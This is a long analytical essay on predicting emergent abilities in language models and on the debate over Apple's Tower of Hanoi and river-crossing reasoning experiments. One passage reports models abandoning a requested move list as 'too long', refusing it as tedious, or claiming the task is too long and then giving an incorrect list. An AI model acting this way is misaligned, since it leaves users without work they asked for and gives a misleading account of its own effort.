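Forecasting works fairly well once models have begun to improve on a task, but it is much harder while every existing model is still guessing. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tried to solve the harder problem by fine-tuning weak models, which means training them further on examples of the task. They found that a fine-tuned model starts to beat chance at a higher pretraining loss, and so earlier, than a model that sees only a few examples in its prompt. Fine-tuning on more examples moves this threshold to a still higher loss.

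They fine-tuned copies of a model with 3 billion parameters on different amounts of data and fitted a curve to the results. If D is the number of examples, the pretraining loss at which the model begins to beat chance is

E(D) = k × (log D)^a + C

where k, a and C come from the data. The researchers then reduced D to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt, which gave a prediction for models without fine-tuning. They checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

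On MMLU, Snell and colleagues could predict the threshold from models trained with 4.3 times less computation than the first model to pass it. The figure was 3.9 for GSM8K, 2.3 for CoLA (a test of grammatical judgment) and 1.9 for CommonsenseQA. This is progress, since Wei had written that some behaviors could not be predicted even from models trained with half the computation. But Snell and colleagues acknowledge that it falls far short of the factor of 1,000 that OpenAI reported for tasks on which models had already begun to improve.

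All four thresholds were already known, and the team compared alternative formulas on the same four tasks, so these results do not show how well the method would work on a new task. Snell and colleagues made one forecast beyond existing models, for APPS, a difficult set of programming problems on which all three LLaMA 2 models scored close to zero. They predicted that scores would start to rise at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, but could not check this without a much larger model trained on the same data. The method also requires a known task with training examples, so it cannot predict an ability that nobody has thought to test.

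Snell and colleagues also gave some support to Du's finding. They used a different model family and a continuous metric based on probability, and still saw abrupt improvement on MMLU and CommonsenseQA.

More recent papers disagree about how predictable scores are. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) treats performance, including on math, code and exact-match tasks, as a predictable function of a few measurable quantities. It allows that an apparent break may come from the metric or from a real change at a certain loss. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes extrapolation as a challenge even with carefully constructed metrics, and proposes replacing the fixed formula with a neural network that takes in more information.

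*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) offers a way to reconcile these views. In controlled experiments, accuracy often follows a simple power law in training computation, but the trend frequently breaks down across real models with different data and training methods. Someone forecasting what a competitor's next model will do faces this second, less predictable case. In October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* still called the suddenness of emergence contested, although according to one of its captions, claimed emergent abilities "evaporate" when the metric changes.

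### The argument from in-context learning

Lu and colleagues challenged emergence on different grounds in *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?*, a 2023 preprint published at a conference in August 2024. In-context learning is the ability to complete a task from a few examples in the prompt. They ran more than 1,000 experiments and found no evidence of emergent reasoning. They argued that in-context learning, together with memory and skill with language, accounts for what models can and cannot do.

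Those experiments cover only standard models because they predate OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, which was released in September 2024. They also address a different question from the mirage paper. As *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models: A Survey* (2025) points out, in-context learning does not necessarily involve abrupt improvement, so showing that an ability comes from in-context learning doesn't establish when the ability will appear or whether it will appear suddenly.

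The University of Bath's press statement, *AI poses no existential threat to humanity new study finds* (2024), went much further. It said that language models cannot acquire new skills without explicit instruction, and concluded that they remain "inherently controllable, predictable and safe." It also said that larger models are highly unlikely to gain complex reasoning skills, but experiments on existing models provide limited support for a forecast about future ones. Needing instructions does not make a model safe either, since a person can instruct it to do harm. The statement acknowledges this risk, and near the end it quotes Iryna Gurevych, who led the research, saying that the results "do not mean that AI is not a threat at all."

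Her co-author Harish Tayyar Madabushi repeated the broader claim in a 2025 post for policymakers, *Large language models are not an existential threat to humanity*. He urged them to focus on existing problems such as fake news, and wrote that there was no evidence of an imminent existential threat from language models. Reasoning models were in public use by then, so his conclusion covered a kind of system that the experiments had not tested.

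Some readers combined the two arguments. In a January 2024 post for Communications of the ACM, *Why there are no emergent properties in Large Language Models*, Mario Antoine Aoun cited both papers to deny outright that these models have emergent properties, although the mirage paper had warned against that reading. He also objected that the usual graphs exaggerate the jumps because their horizontal axis is logarithmic, with each step multiplying model size by ten. Wei had already redrawn one graph with a linear axis and still found a spike between 7 and 13 billion parameters. Wei also defended the logarithmic axis, arguing that developers increase model size by multiples, as Google did with its PaLM models of 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters.

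### What survives of the mirage argument

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo showed that a harsh metric can turn gradual improvement into a sharp curve, as it probably did for GPT-3's arithmetic. But experiments by Du and Zhao give reasons to expect that some sharp changes would remain under other metrics. Even when a suitable metric shows smooth progress, forecasting an ability that no current model has is a separate problem. In Snell's best result, forecasts reached only as far as models trained with about four times as much computation.

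## Apple's puzzle experiments and the conclusions drawn from them

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee and colleagues tested the same models on increasingly large versions of a task, whereas researchers studying emergence had compared models of increasing size on a fixed task. Most of the models were reasoning models, which developers began to release only after the mirage paper was published.

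Apple's researchers chose puzzles because scores on math tests were hard to interpret. Given the same number of tokens, reasoning models and their standard counterparts did about equally well on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. The reasoning models did better on the 2024 AIME, a contest for strong high-school students, and their lead grew on the 2025 contest. The larger lead could mean that reasoning helps more with harder problems, or that the models were trained on the 2024 problems. People scored higher in 2025 than in 2024 while the models scored lower, which supports the second explanation.

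### Four puzzles of adjustable size

Each puzzle has a size, N, that the researchers could raise without changing the basic rules. The models had to write out every move.

- **Tower of Hanoi.** N is the number of disks, and the shortest solution takes 2^N − 1 moves.
- **Checker Jumping.** N red checkers and N blue ones face each other in a line with one empty space between them, and the two colors must swap sides. A checker can slide forward into the space or jump over one checker of the other color, but it can't move back. With one checker of each color, red slides, blue jumps over it, and red slides again. In general, the shortest solution takes (N + 1)^2 − 1 moves.
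- **River Crossing.** N actors and their N agents must cross a river. An actor can't be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too, and the boat can't cross empty. It holds two people for puzzles with two or three pairs and three people for larger ones. Three pairs need 11 crossings.
- **Blocksworld.** N blocks start in two stacks, and the model must combine them into one stack that alternates between the two, moving only the top block of a stack each time. There is one empty position to work with. The length of the shortest solution grows roughly in proportion to N.

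Raising N from 5 to 10 lengthens the Tower of Hanoi solution from 31 moves to 1,023, but the Checker Jumping solution only from 35 to 120. A longer solution also isn't necessarily harder to find. The Tower of Hanoi has a simple procedure that works at every size, whereas River Crossing requires a search through many possible crossings, most of which don't lead to a solution.

Shojaee and colleagues mainly compared Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking to the same model without it, and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 to its standard model V3. They also measured the accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini at two levels of reasoning effort, and of a smaller model derived from R1. They collected 25 responses from each model at each puzzle size, and allowed the Claude and DeepSeek models up to 64,000 tokens per response.

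A simulator for each puzzle carried out the model's listed moves one at a time, checked them against the rules and compared the final position with the goal. The researchers scored answers by exact match, but the simulator also recorded where the first error occurred, which is an advantage over tests that record only a final score.

### Three ranges of difficulty

On the smallest puzzles, the standard models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and both kinds failed on the largest ones.

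A standard model usually writes less per attempt, so it can make more attempts with the same number of tokens. To allow for this, Shojaee and colleagues also compared the models by the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability q, that chance is

P(at least one of k attempts right) = 1 − (1 − q)^k

If the chance of success on each attempt is q = 0.1, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success. Both kinds of model still failed on the largest puzzles when one success in several attempts was enough, so the failures were not just bad luck on single attempts.

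As the puzzles got harder, every reasoning model in the study eventually reached what the researchers call accuracy collapse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking solved the Tower of Hanoi almost perfectly with five disks, but produced almost no correct solutions in its thinking with eight or more. Across different puzzles, solution length did not predict where a model would fail. Reasoning models solved more than half of the Tower of Hanoi puzzles that needed about 100 moves, yet consistently failed River Crossing puzzles that needed about ten.

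As the puzzles grew, the models wrote more thinking tokens, but near the point of collapse they unexpectedly began to write fewer, even though they were well below the token limit. Shojaee and colleagues interpreted this as a sign of a fundamental limit on how reasoning effort scales with difficulty. The drop has other possible explanations, including that the models cut their reasoning short because the full answers were too long to write out.

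### Inside the thinking

The researchers also examined Claude's thinking. They instructed models to write a complete list of moves for each possible solution they explored. A program extracted these lists, removed duplicates, tested each remaining list in the simulator and recorded how far into the thinking it appeared.

On easy puzzles, Claude often found a correct solution early and then kept exploring wrong ones, which researchers call overthinking. On harder puzzles, it tried wrong solutions first and found a correct one late. Beyond the point of collapse, it found no correct solutions. This method only detects complete lists of moves, so it would miss cases where a model worked out the right strategy without writing a full solution.

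The appendix includes two sample transcripts, which contain details that the averages leave out. In one, a model solves the two-disk Tower of Hanoi in three moves and then goes over the same solution at least six more times. It does this partly because it keeps returning to what it takes to be a misprint in the description of the goal, so the transcript is not as clear a case of overthinking as it looks.

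The other transcript is stronger evidence against the models. Given a River Crossing puzzle with two pairs, the model rejects legal moves, misses an illegal one and confidently gives a wrong five-move answer. The standard instructions for this puzzle include a valid five-move solution for two pairs. The answer's length can't explain this failure, but one selected transcript doesn't show how often such failures happen.

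### Putting the algorithm in the prompt

In another experiment, Shojaee and colleagues gave the models a procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi. To move n disks, the solver moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to its destination, and then moves the n − 1 disks onto the largest disk. The solver moves each smaller stack the same way, until only one disk remains.

The researchers expected the models to do better when given a procedure, because following one should take much less work than finding one. But accuracy did not improve, and the models collapsed at roughly the same number of disks. The team later repeated the experiment on Checker Jumping, again with no gain. They concluded that the models struggle both to find a strategy and to carry out and check a long series of steps.

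In *Beware General Claims about Generalizable Reasoning* (2025), AI researcher Lawrence Chan attributes the Tower of Hanoi result to the difficulty of executing the algorithm by hand for hundreds or thousands of steps. He argues that the models already knew the algorithm, so putting it in the prompt gave them no new information. To explain the Checker Jumping result in the same way, he would have to show that the models also knew the procedure for that puzzle.

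Chan and the Apple team agree that execution is a problem, and the experiment supports them. But this makes the Tower of Hanoi weaker evidence for the paper's broader claim that the models lack general problem-solving ability. Someone who makes a mistake while copying out a known procedure may still solve unfamiliar problems well.

### The step to "fundamental barriers"

Shojaee and colleagues suggest in their conclusion that "current approaches may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning," but a few sentences earlier they state without qualification that their findings reveal "fundamental limitations in current models."

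The limitations paragraph that follows is much more cautious. It calls the puzzles "a narrow slice of reasoning tasks" that may not represent real-world or knowledge-heavy problems. It says the researchers had only outside access to most of the closed models, so they could not examine the models' internals. It also says the results may not transfer to fields where nobody can check every step exactly.

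These admissions undercut the conclusion. To show a fundamental barrier to general reasoning, the researchers would need evidence that the failures extend beyond four puzzles, that they come from something basic in how the models work, and that further development along the same lines won't remove them. The experiments provide little evidence for any of these claims and give some reason to doubt the last one. The reasoning models collapsed at larger puzzle sizes than their standard counterparts, so a change in training had already moved the limit.

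The product rule also implies that even rare errors cause a collapse if N keeps growing, so finding one is less informative than it sounds. The more important questions are where the collapse occurs, how quickly newer models push it to larger N, and whether the failures have a common cause.

The introduction to the first version says that performance collapses "to zero." A revised version says "near-zero," which is more accurate because 25 attempts can't establish that a model never succeeds. A run of zeros at several larger puzzle sizes is stronger evidence, but it still doesn't prove that the true success rate is exactly zero.

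Shojaee and colleagues also removed the words "crucial" and "true" from the abstract, which originally said that the findings raise "crucial questions about their true reasoning capabilities." The earlier wording remains on Apple's website. The revised paper still includes the sentence about "fundamental barriers" and a passage stating that the performance of both kinds of model "collapsed to zero."

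### How the paper was received

The paper quickly drew attention outside the research community. In an opinion piece for *The Guardian*, cognitive scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus said that it had taken the tech world by storm and described it as "all but eviscerating" the popular notion that language models can reason reliably. He also quoted a post by the venture capitalist Josh Wolfe, who wrote that Apple had "GaryMarcus'd" the models' reasoning ability, which Marcus took as a compliment.

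The experiments support his use of the word "reliably." The tested models were unreliable on these puzzles, and anyone planning to use one for a long, exact procedure would have good reason to worry. But as Chan points out, Marcus also used the Tower of Hanoi in that article as evidence of fundamental limitations, which is a much larger claim.

Marcus had already written a Substack essay about the paper, and Chan disputes that the results were a "knockout blow" to the current approach. According to Chan, Marcus acknowledged that people also make mistakes on long puzzles, but argued that an artificial general intelligence should consistently manage tasks such as writing out the eight-disk solution. That is a view about what deserves to be called general intelligence, and the puzzle results can't establish that it is right, though they can show whether a model meets Marcus's standard.

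In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, posted on 15 June, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) said that he had skimmed the study and saw it as a more thorough example of the many trick questions that expose failings in language models. That is a little unfair to the researchers, because trick questions usually rely on misleading wording, while these puzzles come with explicit rules and get harder mainly by getting larger.

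### Can toy puzzles show general limits?

Chan places the paper in a 60-year history of claims that neural networks have fundamental limits. In the late 1960s, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that a network with a single layer can't compute XOR, a function that is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The result was correct, but networks with more layers don't have this limitation. Chan sees the same pattern in many later critiques, in which someone finds a simple task that a network fails and concludes that its more impressive achievements come from memorization.

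Chan objects that this treats reasoning as something a system either has or lacks. People use rules of thumb that work well in some situations and badly in others, and he thinks models should be judged by how well their rules of thumb carry over to tasks that matter. He doubts he could write out all 1,023 moves for ten disks without an error and says he would write a program instead. The models can do that too, and he takes their ability to explain the solution as evidence that they understand the puzzle.

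He sets three requirements for a convincing argument that language models face a fundamental limit:

1. It should rest on a strong empirical trend or an applicable theoretical result, rather than a few toy examples.
2. It should address the abilities that make people optimistic about the models, such as writing code, and explain why the limit will matter there.
3. It should explain why the limit will persist as researchers try to overcome it.

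The Apple paper meets none of these criteria. It reports no trend across successive generations of models, gives no theory of why the collapse occurs, and barely discusses the practical tasks on which the same models do well. Lawsen reached a similar conclusion in his comment, mainly because of the token limit and the impossible River Crossing puzzles. He called the results "valuable engineering insights" that do not support claims about fundamental limits.

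Chan's argument also has weaknesses. The Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, so a model could reproduce a program and an explanation from memory without understanding either. He investigated only two of the four puzzles in detail, but wrote that he would be surprised if the other two did not have similar problems. He also describes the paper as claiming that language models "cannot" reason, when it concludes only that they fail to develop general reasoning beyond certain levels of complexity.

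Researchers have good reasons to use toy puzzles. They can state all the rules, change a puzzle's size while keeping its logic the same, and check every step, which is rarely possible with real work. Failures also matter in themselves if people want to trust a system with long procedures. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google whose lab published similar results, told Quanta Magazine in *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) that an AI system should be able to apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not anyone calls it reasoning.

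The best defense of the Apple paper may be in one of Chan's own footnotes. He noticed that models seemed to do much better on River Crossing with three pairs when he called it "jealous husbands" or "missionaries and cannibals," the puzzle's usual names. Sometimes the final answer was correct even though the model had not reached it in its thinking. Chan concludes that the models were probably recalling a memorized solution.

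This is better evidence of limited generalization than the collapse on the Tower of Hanoi, because the solution has only 11 crossings and the logic is the same under every name. But Chan gives no success rates, so the finding still needs a proper experiment. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that the models may have failed because River Crossing puzzles with more than two pairs are rare on the web, while Chan easily found solutions for three pairs, including on Wikipedia. Both could be partly right if the models had memorized the puzzle under its usual names and did not recognize the version with actors and agents.

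The Tower of Hanoi's familiarity complicates the paper's claim that puzzles avoid contamination. The researchers could generate new sizes of the puzzle, but the puzzle itself was already well known. If models do better on puzzles that appeared in their training data, comparing their scores on two puzzles measures familiarity as well as reasoning.

A year later, researchers still disagreed about what the experiments had shown. Subbarao Kambhampati, whose work argued that language models can't plan, told Quanta Magazine that the Apple team had exposed an "inference horizon," the limit on how many steps a model's training lets it follow. He said newer models appeared to have pushed this horizon further, though unevenly. In this interpretation, the failures were real but didn't reveal a fixed barrier. It doesn't predict how far the horizon can move.

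Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI called Apple's results "wrong." He blamed a training quirk in now-obsolete models and said models from GPT-5.5 onward don't have the problem. If he is right about the cause, the results may still have been accurate for the 2025 models. Bubeck said it would be interesting to revisit the results, but the article reports no new puzzle scores from him.

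## Did the models run out of room to write the answer?

In the most popular reply to the Apple paper, Alex Lawsen of the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy argued that the models failed at Tower of Hanoi because the complete answers were too long for them to write. Lawsen produced the reply in June 2025 with Anthropic's Claude Opus, which wrote most of it. Lawsen also argued that Apple's scoring program could not distinguish a model that was unable to solve a puzzle from one that didn't write out the whole solution. Similarly, Willison described puzzles that grow until even reasoning models run out of output tokens.

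### Counting the tokens

Apple's prompt asked for each move as three numbers in brackets: the disk, the peg it leaves and the peg it goes to. Lawsen counted about 10 tokens per move with OpenAI's tokenizer, a program that splits text into tokens. The list of moves for N disks therefore takes about

tokens ≈ 10 × (2^N − 1)

plus a little for formatting. The Claude and DeepSeek models' 64,000 tokens had to cover both the thinking and the answer. Shojaee and colleagues asked for the complete list in each, so a model that followed the instructions would write it at least twice.

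| Disks | Moves | Tokens, list written once | Tokens, list written twice | Complete lists that fit in 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 2,540 | 50 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 5,100 | 25 |
| 9 | 511 | 5,110 | 10,220 | 12 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 20,460 | 6 |
| 11 | 2,047 | 20,470 | 40,940 | 3 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 81,900 | 1 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 163,820 | 0 |

With 13 disks, even a model that did no thinking would run out of tokens before it finished the list of moves. With 12, a model could finish only if it wrote the list no more than once. But the eight-disk list takes only 4% of the token budget, and most of the models' accuracy had already collapsed at that size.

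The figure of 10 tokens per move is an estimate, since Anthropic and DeepSeek divide text into tokens differently. For eight disks, the answer would fill the budget only if each move took about 250 tokens, 25 times the estimate.

The limit could matter somewhat with fewer than 12 disks. The budget allows about 60 tokens per move for the whole response with ten disks and about 30 with eleven, which could be too little for a model that carefully notes where every disk is after each move. But the limit can't explain a collapse at eight disks.

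The first version of the Apple paper also included much larger puzzles. Lawrence Chan pointed out in *Beware General Claims about Generalizable Reasoning* that none of the models could write a full answer for 15 or 20 disks. Fifteen disks would take about 328,000 tokens, so a score of zero at that size is no evidence about reasoning.

### The first version of the reply

Lawsen's first version put the limit much lower, because it assumed that a model had to write out its list of moves again at every step. After the first move the list has one entry, after the second it has two, and so on. For a solution of M moves, the total is

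tokens ≈ 10 × (1 + 2 + … + M) = 5 × M × (M + 1)

Each added disk now roughly quadruples the number of tokens needed, instead of doubling it. Seven disks would take 81,280 tokens and eight would take 326,400, so a model limited to 64,000 tokens could manage only six. The models had failed at close to that number, so the token limit seemed to explain the failures almost completely.

Several people objected to this assumption, saying that models solving large puzzles skip the intermediate lists and go straight to the final one. Apple's results also contradict it, since DeepSeek's R1 solved about 18% of the eight-disk puzzles within its budget of 64,000 tokens.

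The first version also contradicted itself, giving a figure of 5 tokens per move but using 10 in its formulas. Many readers blamed the errors on Claude, and Lawsen replied in a footnote that a human had suggested the assumption about repeated lists after reading a draft. That draft, written entirely by Opus, had assumed that token use grows in proportion to the number of moves.

In the second version, Lawsen returned to that simpler assumption and put the limit at 12 to 13 disks. He acknowledged that most models collapsed before nine disks, "well before these theoretical limits." The token limit therefore can't explain Apple's main result on the puzzle. Lawsen nevertheless wrote that his high-level conclusion was unchanged, because the models could be stopping on their own before they reached the limit. The token arithmetic doesn't support this different claim.

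### Evidence that the models stopped early

Lawsen's main evidence was a sentence that a Twitter user had found while repeating the Tower of Hanoi test. The model had written, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here." Lawsen gives no count of how often this happened.

Chan saw something similar when he repeated part of the experiment. With nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the task needed too many tokens, gave the correct algorithm, and then produced an incorrect list of moves without reasoning about it. Claude Opus 4, which Apple had not tested, often refused to try in Anthropic's chatbot app. It called the ten-disk puzzle "extremely tedious and error prone."

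These observations offer a good explanation for why the models wrote fewer thinking tokens on the largest puzzles, since a model that decides not to work through a thousand moves will also think less. Chan considers that decision good judgment.

The explanation is weaker for eight disks. Chan reports the behavior only from nine disks up, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet already produced almost no correct eight-disk solutions in its thinking. He doesn't report success rates or how many responses he read. The refusals in the chatbot app are even weaker evidence, because the app may give the model instructions that Apple's tests did not include.

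Stopping early could also be a failure itself. Lawsen calls it a reasonable engineering decision but also suggests that the models may misjudge how much they can write. A model that gives up on a 2,550-token list with 64,000 tokens available has misjudged this, and has failed to give the complete list it was clearly asked for. Declining is easier to justify with ten disks, because one mistake ruins the answer and a short program would probably be more useful. But it doesn't help anyone to decline and then give a wrong list, as Claude did in Chan's test.

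Shojaee and colleagues answered the token-limit objection in an appendix to their revised paper. They removed all Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and pointed out that the collapse began at seven or eight disks, well within the token budget. With eight disks, the first error typically came around move 40 of 255, though the appendix also gives a figure of around move 50. With ten disks, it typically came within the first 100 of 1,023 moves.

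An error early in the list of moves is strong evidence that the token limit didn't cause the failure. If the limit had cut off a correct answer, every move before the cutoff would have been correct. An error at move 40 comes only about 400 tokens into the list.

The average position of the first error is weaker evidence against early stopping, because it doesn't show whether a model was still working carefully when it made the mistake or was writing moves without checking them. Claude sometimes got past move 100 with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign that Claude applied its strategy inconsistently, but it would also fit Chan's account, in which the model puts less work into an answer it has described as too long.

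Apple's filtering makes this harder to settle, because the researchers kept only responses in the requested format, which included a list of moves. The filter would probably exclude outright refusals but keep a response that complained about length and then gave a careless list. Someone could compare the error rates of eight-disk responses with and without such complaints.

The revised paper also didn't remove every puzzle that was too long. A model that wrote the 12-disk list in its thinking and again in its answer, as the prompt asked, would need about 81,900 tokens. Shojaee and colleagues should probably have stopped at 11 disks, although stopping there wouldn't affect the collapse at eight.

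### Asking for a few moves at a time

A more direct test is to remove the need for a long answer. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) did this with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers gave the model the current position of the disks and asked for only a fixed number of next moves. They then made a new request from the position it had reached, and repeated this until it solved the puzzle or made a mistake. They tested three to ten disks, with ten trials for each size.

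This should have helped a lot if the models had failed only because the answers were long. But the success rate still fell as the puzzle grew, and the model failed consistently from around eight disks on. The researchers found no significant improvement over Apple's results.

This counts against both forms of Lawsen's argument, since the model had plenty of room for each reply and the request was not especially tedious. Gemini 2.5 Pro was not among the models Apple tested, however, so the result doesn't show that those models failed for the same reason. The comparison is also rough, because Apple had not published its exact success rates and Dellibarda Varela and colleagues estimated them from the graphs.

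Ten trials per size is a small sample. Even if a model fails all ten, its true success rate could be as high as about 26% at the usual 95% confidence level. The general decline across several sizes is more convincing than the result at any one size.

Splitting the puzzle up also leaves some of the difficulty in place. The model still has to get every move right, so small errors can accumulate over the whole solution. It also has to continue from the middle of a puzzle, whereas the familiar recursive procedure starts with all the disks on one peg. A model that can carry out that procedure from the start might still fail from a position halfway through.

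Dellibarda Varela and colleagues are inconsistent about what their experiment shows. In the abstract, they write that the failures were "not purely" due to output limits and partly due to limits in cognition, which is a fair reading. In the discussion, they conclude that the difficulty comes from the structure of the puzzle and not the length of the output. They didn't compare the two methods on the same model, so they can't rule out that length made some difference.

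They also tried having two copies of the model solve the puzzle together. The copies took turns proposing the next few moves and shared a record of what had happened. This worked worse than using one copy, and the pair began to struggle with only four disks. In most trials they made no illegal moves but kept moving disks back and forth without getting closer to the goal.

Reasoning models can normally solve the four-disk puzzle, which takes 15 moves, so the result mainly reflects a problem with the two-copy arrangement. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues interpret the long, fruitless exchanges as a sign that the models believed they could solve the puzzle, but models stuck in a loop would use just as many tokens whatever they believed. The paper's other explanation, that the models could not organize a long series of moves into a coherent strategy, fits the looping better.

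### Does writing a program count?

Lawsen also tried to show that the models understood the puzzle by asking them to write a function in the programming language Lua that would print the solution for 15 disks. He reports "very high accuracy" from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5, all in under 5,000 tokens.

He gives no success rates or number of trials, and acknowledges in a footnote that he couldn't afford enough trials for a strong statistical test. He also says he tested "the same models," but Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the only one of them in Apple's study, which used the smaller o3-mini rather than o3.

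The result with 15 disks sounds more impressive than it is, because the recursive program is the same few lines for three disks as for 15, except for the number. A model that can write it for a small puzzle has nothing more to work out for a large one. The technology news site Fudzilla nevertheless compared the two tests directly, reporting that the models had handled puzzles seven disks beyond the point where Apple said they failed.

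There is still a reasonable case for counting the program. It specifies all 32,767 moves exactly and works for any number of disks, so in one sense it is more general than any list, and for most practical purposes it is better. Chan argues that people should judge a complete AI system, including a tool for running code, rather than the language model alone, since ordinary chatbot apps already provide such a tool.

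Shojaee and colleagues replied that they wanted to study how models reason, and that a correct final answer was not enough. They added that programs for all four puzzles probably appear in the training data. They compared their test to a math exam where students must solve integrals by hand. The teacher already knows the answers and wants to see whether the students understand the method.

The exam comparison supports part of their argument. If a model has memorized the program, writing it down is poor evidence that it could solve an unfamiliar puzzle. But a long list of moves is also a strange way to test understanding. A student who explains the method correctly but makes an arithmetic slip on line 40 would usually get most of the marks, whereas a model that makes one wrong move gets no credit under Apple's accuracy score.

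They also argue that a system can use tools effectively without understanding the problem. They cite the Chinese room, philosopher John Searle's thought experiment about a person who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding the language. But someone could follow the rules of the Tower of Hanoi just as blindly, so by the same argument, a perfect list of moves wouldn't prove understanding either.

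Their last argument is that a model can't be expected to write complex code or coordinate several tools if it can't reliably carry out a series of steps. The evidence from the time doesn't support this prediction well. Chan noted in June 2025 that models could often complete software tasks that take a person an hour. Programs can also be tested and corrected, so an occasional slip matters much less.

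Lawsen's test and Apple's test measure different abilities, and a model can have one without the other. That would also explain why giving the models the algorithm did not improve their accuracy. A better test of understanding would be to have a model write a program that solves a newly invented puzzle, since it couldn't copy the program from its training data. Shojaee and colleagues come close to suggesting this when they write that tools become valuable for problems without a known program.

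### A joke that people took seriously

Lawsen had intended the comment as a joke. Its title parodied Apple's, and its first version listed "C. Opus" of Anthropic as an author. He later removed the name because the preprint server doesn't allow AI systems as authors, although he wrote that Claude had done enough to deserve first authorship.

Many readers didn't realize the comment was a joke. On 13 June, ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Did Apple researchers overstate “The Illusion of Thinking” in reasoning models* (2025) presented it as an attempt to debunk the paper, noting only that "C. Opus" might be Claude. Fudzilla also treated it as a serious refutation and wrote that Apple's team had confused typing quickly with thinking deeply.

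According to The Decoder, Lawsen then wrote an essay describing the comment as a joke full of errors and its sudden popularity as "kind of scary." He had meant it as obvious satire, but a researcher told him about regularly reviewing conference submissions of about the same quality. "That's when I realised I'd messed up," he wrote, in a passage that the blogger Tim Kellogg (2025) quotes in *Bluesky Thread*.

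People kept citing it after the explanation. In September 2025, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues still described Lawsen as leading the defense of reasoning models against Apple. Lawsen probably added to the confusion by answering objections, fixing the calculations and drawing a serious conclusion in the corrected version.

In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus called the comment an "error-ridden joke" and compared it to the Sokal hoax, in which a physicist got a nonsense article published in an academic journal. He found it pathetic that people were still sharing it as a refutation. He was right that its main calculation was wrong, but Kellogg noted that it also identified real problems, including an impossible puzzle. Apple later removed the impossible River Crossing puzzles and the longest Tower of Hanoi ones.

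### Marcus's answers to the critics

Marcus had already responded to the token-limit argument in his own essay, also called *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, which Willison's post linked to. He called the argument clever and partly true, and said Apple's researchers should have addressed it for the largest puzzles. But he pointed out that it didn't explain the failures on the eight-disk puzzle, which takes only 255 moves. The token arithmetic supports him, and Lawsen concedes the point in his second version.

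He then went further and asked why anyone would trust a language model with military strategy or molecular biology if it can't reliably solve the Tower of Hanoi. Work in those fields is harder in many ways, but it rarely requires writing out hundreds of steps with no errors and no chance to check them, which many good biologists couldn't do.

Marcus agreed that models could sometimes solve the puzzles with code. He saw this as a victory for his long-held view that AI should combine neural networks with symbolic methods, such as logic and computer programs. That is a reasonable argument about how to build useful systems. It also concedes much of Chan's point, since a language model that writes and runs its own code already combines the two.

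Some of the other replies were easier to dismiss. Critics attacked the paper because its first author, Parshin Shojaee, was an intern, and Marcus rightly answered that this has no bearing on its quality. When others observed that people make mistakes too, he pointed out that conventional programs solve the Tower of Hanoi perfectly. This is a good reason to use a conventional program for the puzzle, but it doesn't establish why the language models failed.

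He answered the objection that four puzzles are too few by saying that their results agree with dozens of earlier papers. Those papers may well show that models often fail on unfamiliar or complex problems. But the number of papers doesn't show that the failures have the same cause, and similar results from other tests don't fix a flaw in this one.

Marcus made a stronger point about larger models. He accepted that they might do better, but said nobody could know in advance which model would be good enough for a given task. A user who saw a model solve six disks might assume it had mastered the puzzle, then find that it failed with eight. He called this "ominous," and it is a problem for anyone who relies on a few successful trials. But under the product rule, such a drop can happen even if the model is just as accurate on each move.

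## Small errors over long solutions

DeepSeek's R1 solved 18.2% of Apple's eight-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzles. If R1 makes mistakes at a constant rate, independently from one move to the next, the product rule implies that it gets about one move in 150 wrong. The table shows its predicted success with other numbers of disks at that error rate.

| Disks | Moves | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 81% |
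| 6 | 63 | 66% |
| 7 | 127 | 43% |
| 8 | 255 | 18% (used to set the rate) |
| 9 | 511 | 3% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.1% |

Shojaee and colleagues report that R1's accuracy collapsed at nine disks. A model with a true success rate of 3% would fail 25 attempts in a row nearly half the time, so a small, constant error rate is enough to explain the collapse. The estimate is rough because the 18.2% comes from only about 25 responses.

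The same calculation fails for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was nearly perfect at five disks and collapsed at eight. If "nearly perfect" means 95%, Claude got about one move in 600 wrong on the five-disk puzzle, and the product rule predicts 66% success at eight disks. Claude must therefore have made more errors per move as the puzzle grew. Its reasoning may have got worse, or the same reasoning may have become harder to carry out, but accuracy alone doesn't show which.

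### Do errors have to compound?

In *Faith and Fate*, Nouha Dziri and colleagues applied the product rule to the steps of a problem. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has made a similar argument about every token a model writes. If a model can't recover from a wrong token, even an error rate of 1 in 10,000 gives a 10,000-token response only a 37% chance of staying correct, and a 50,000-token response less than a 1% chance.

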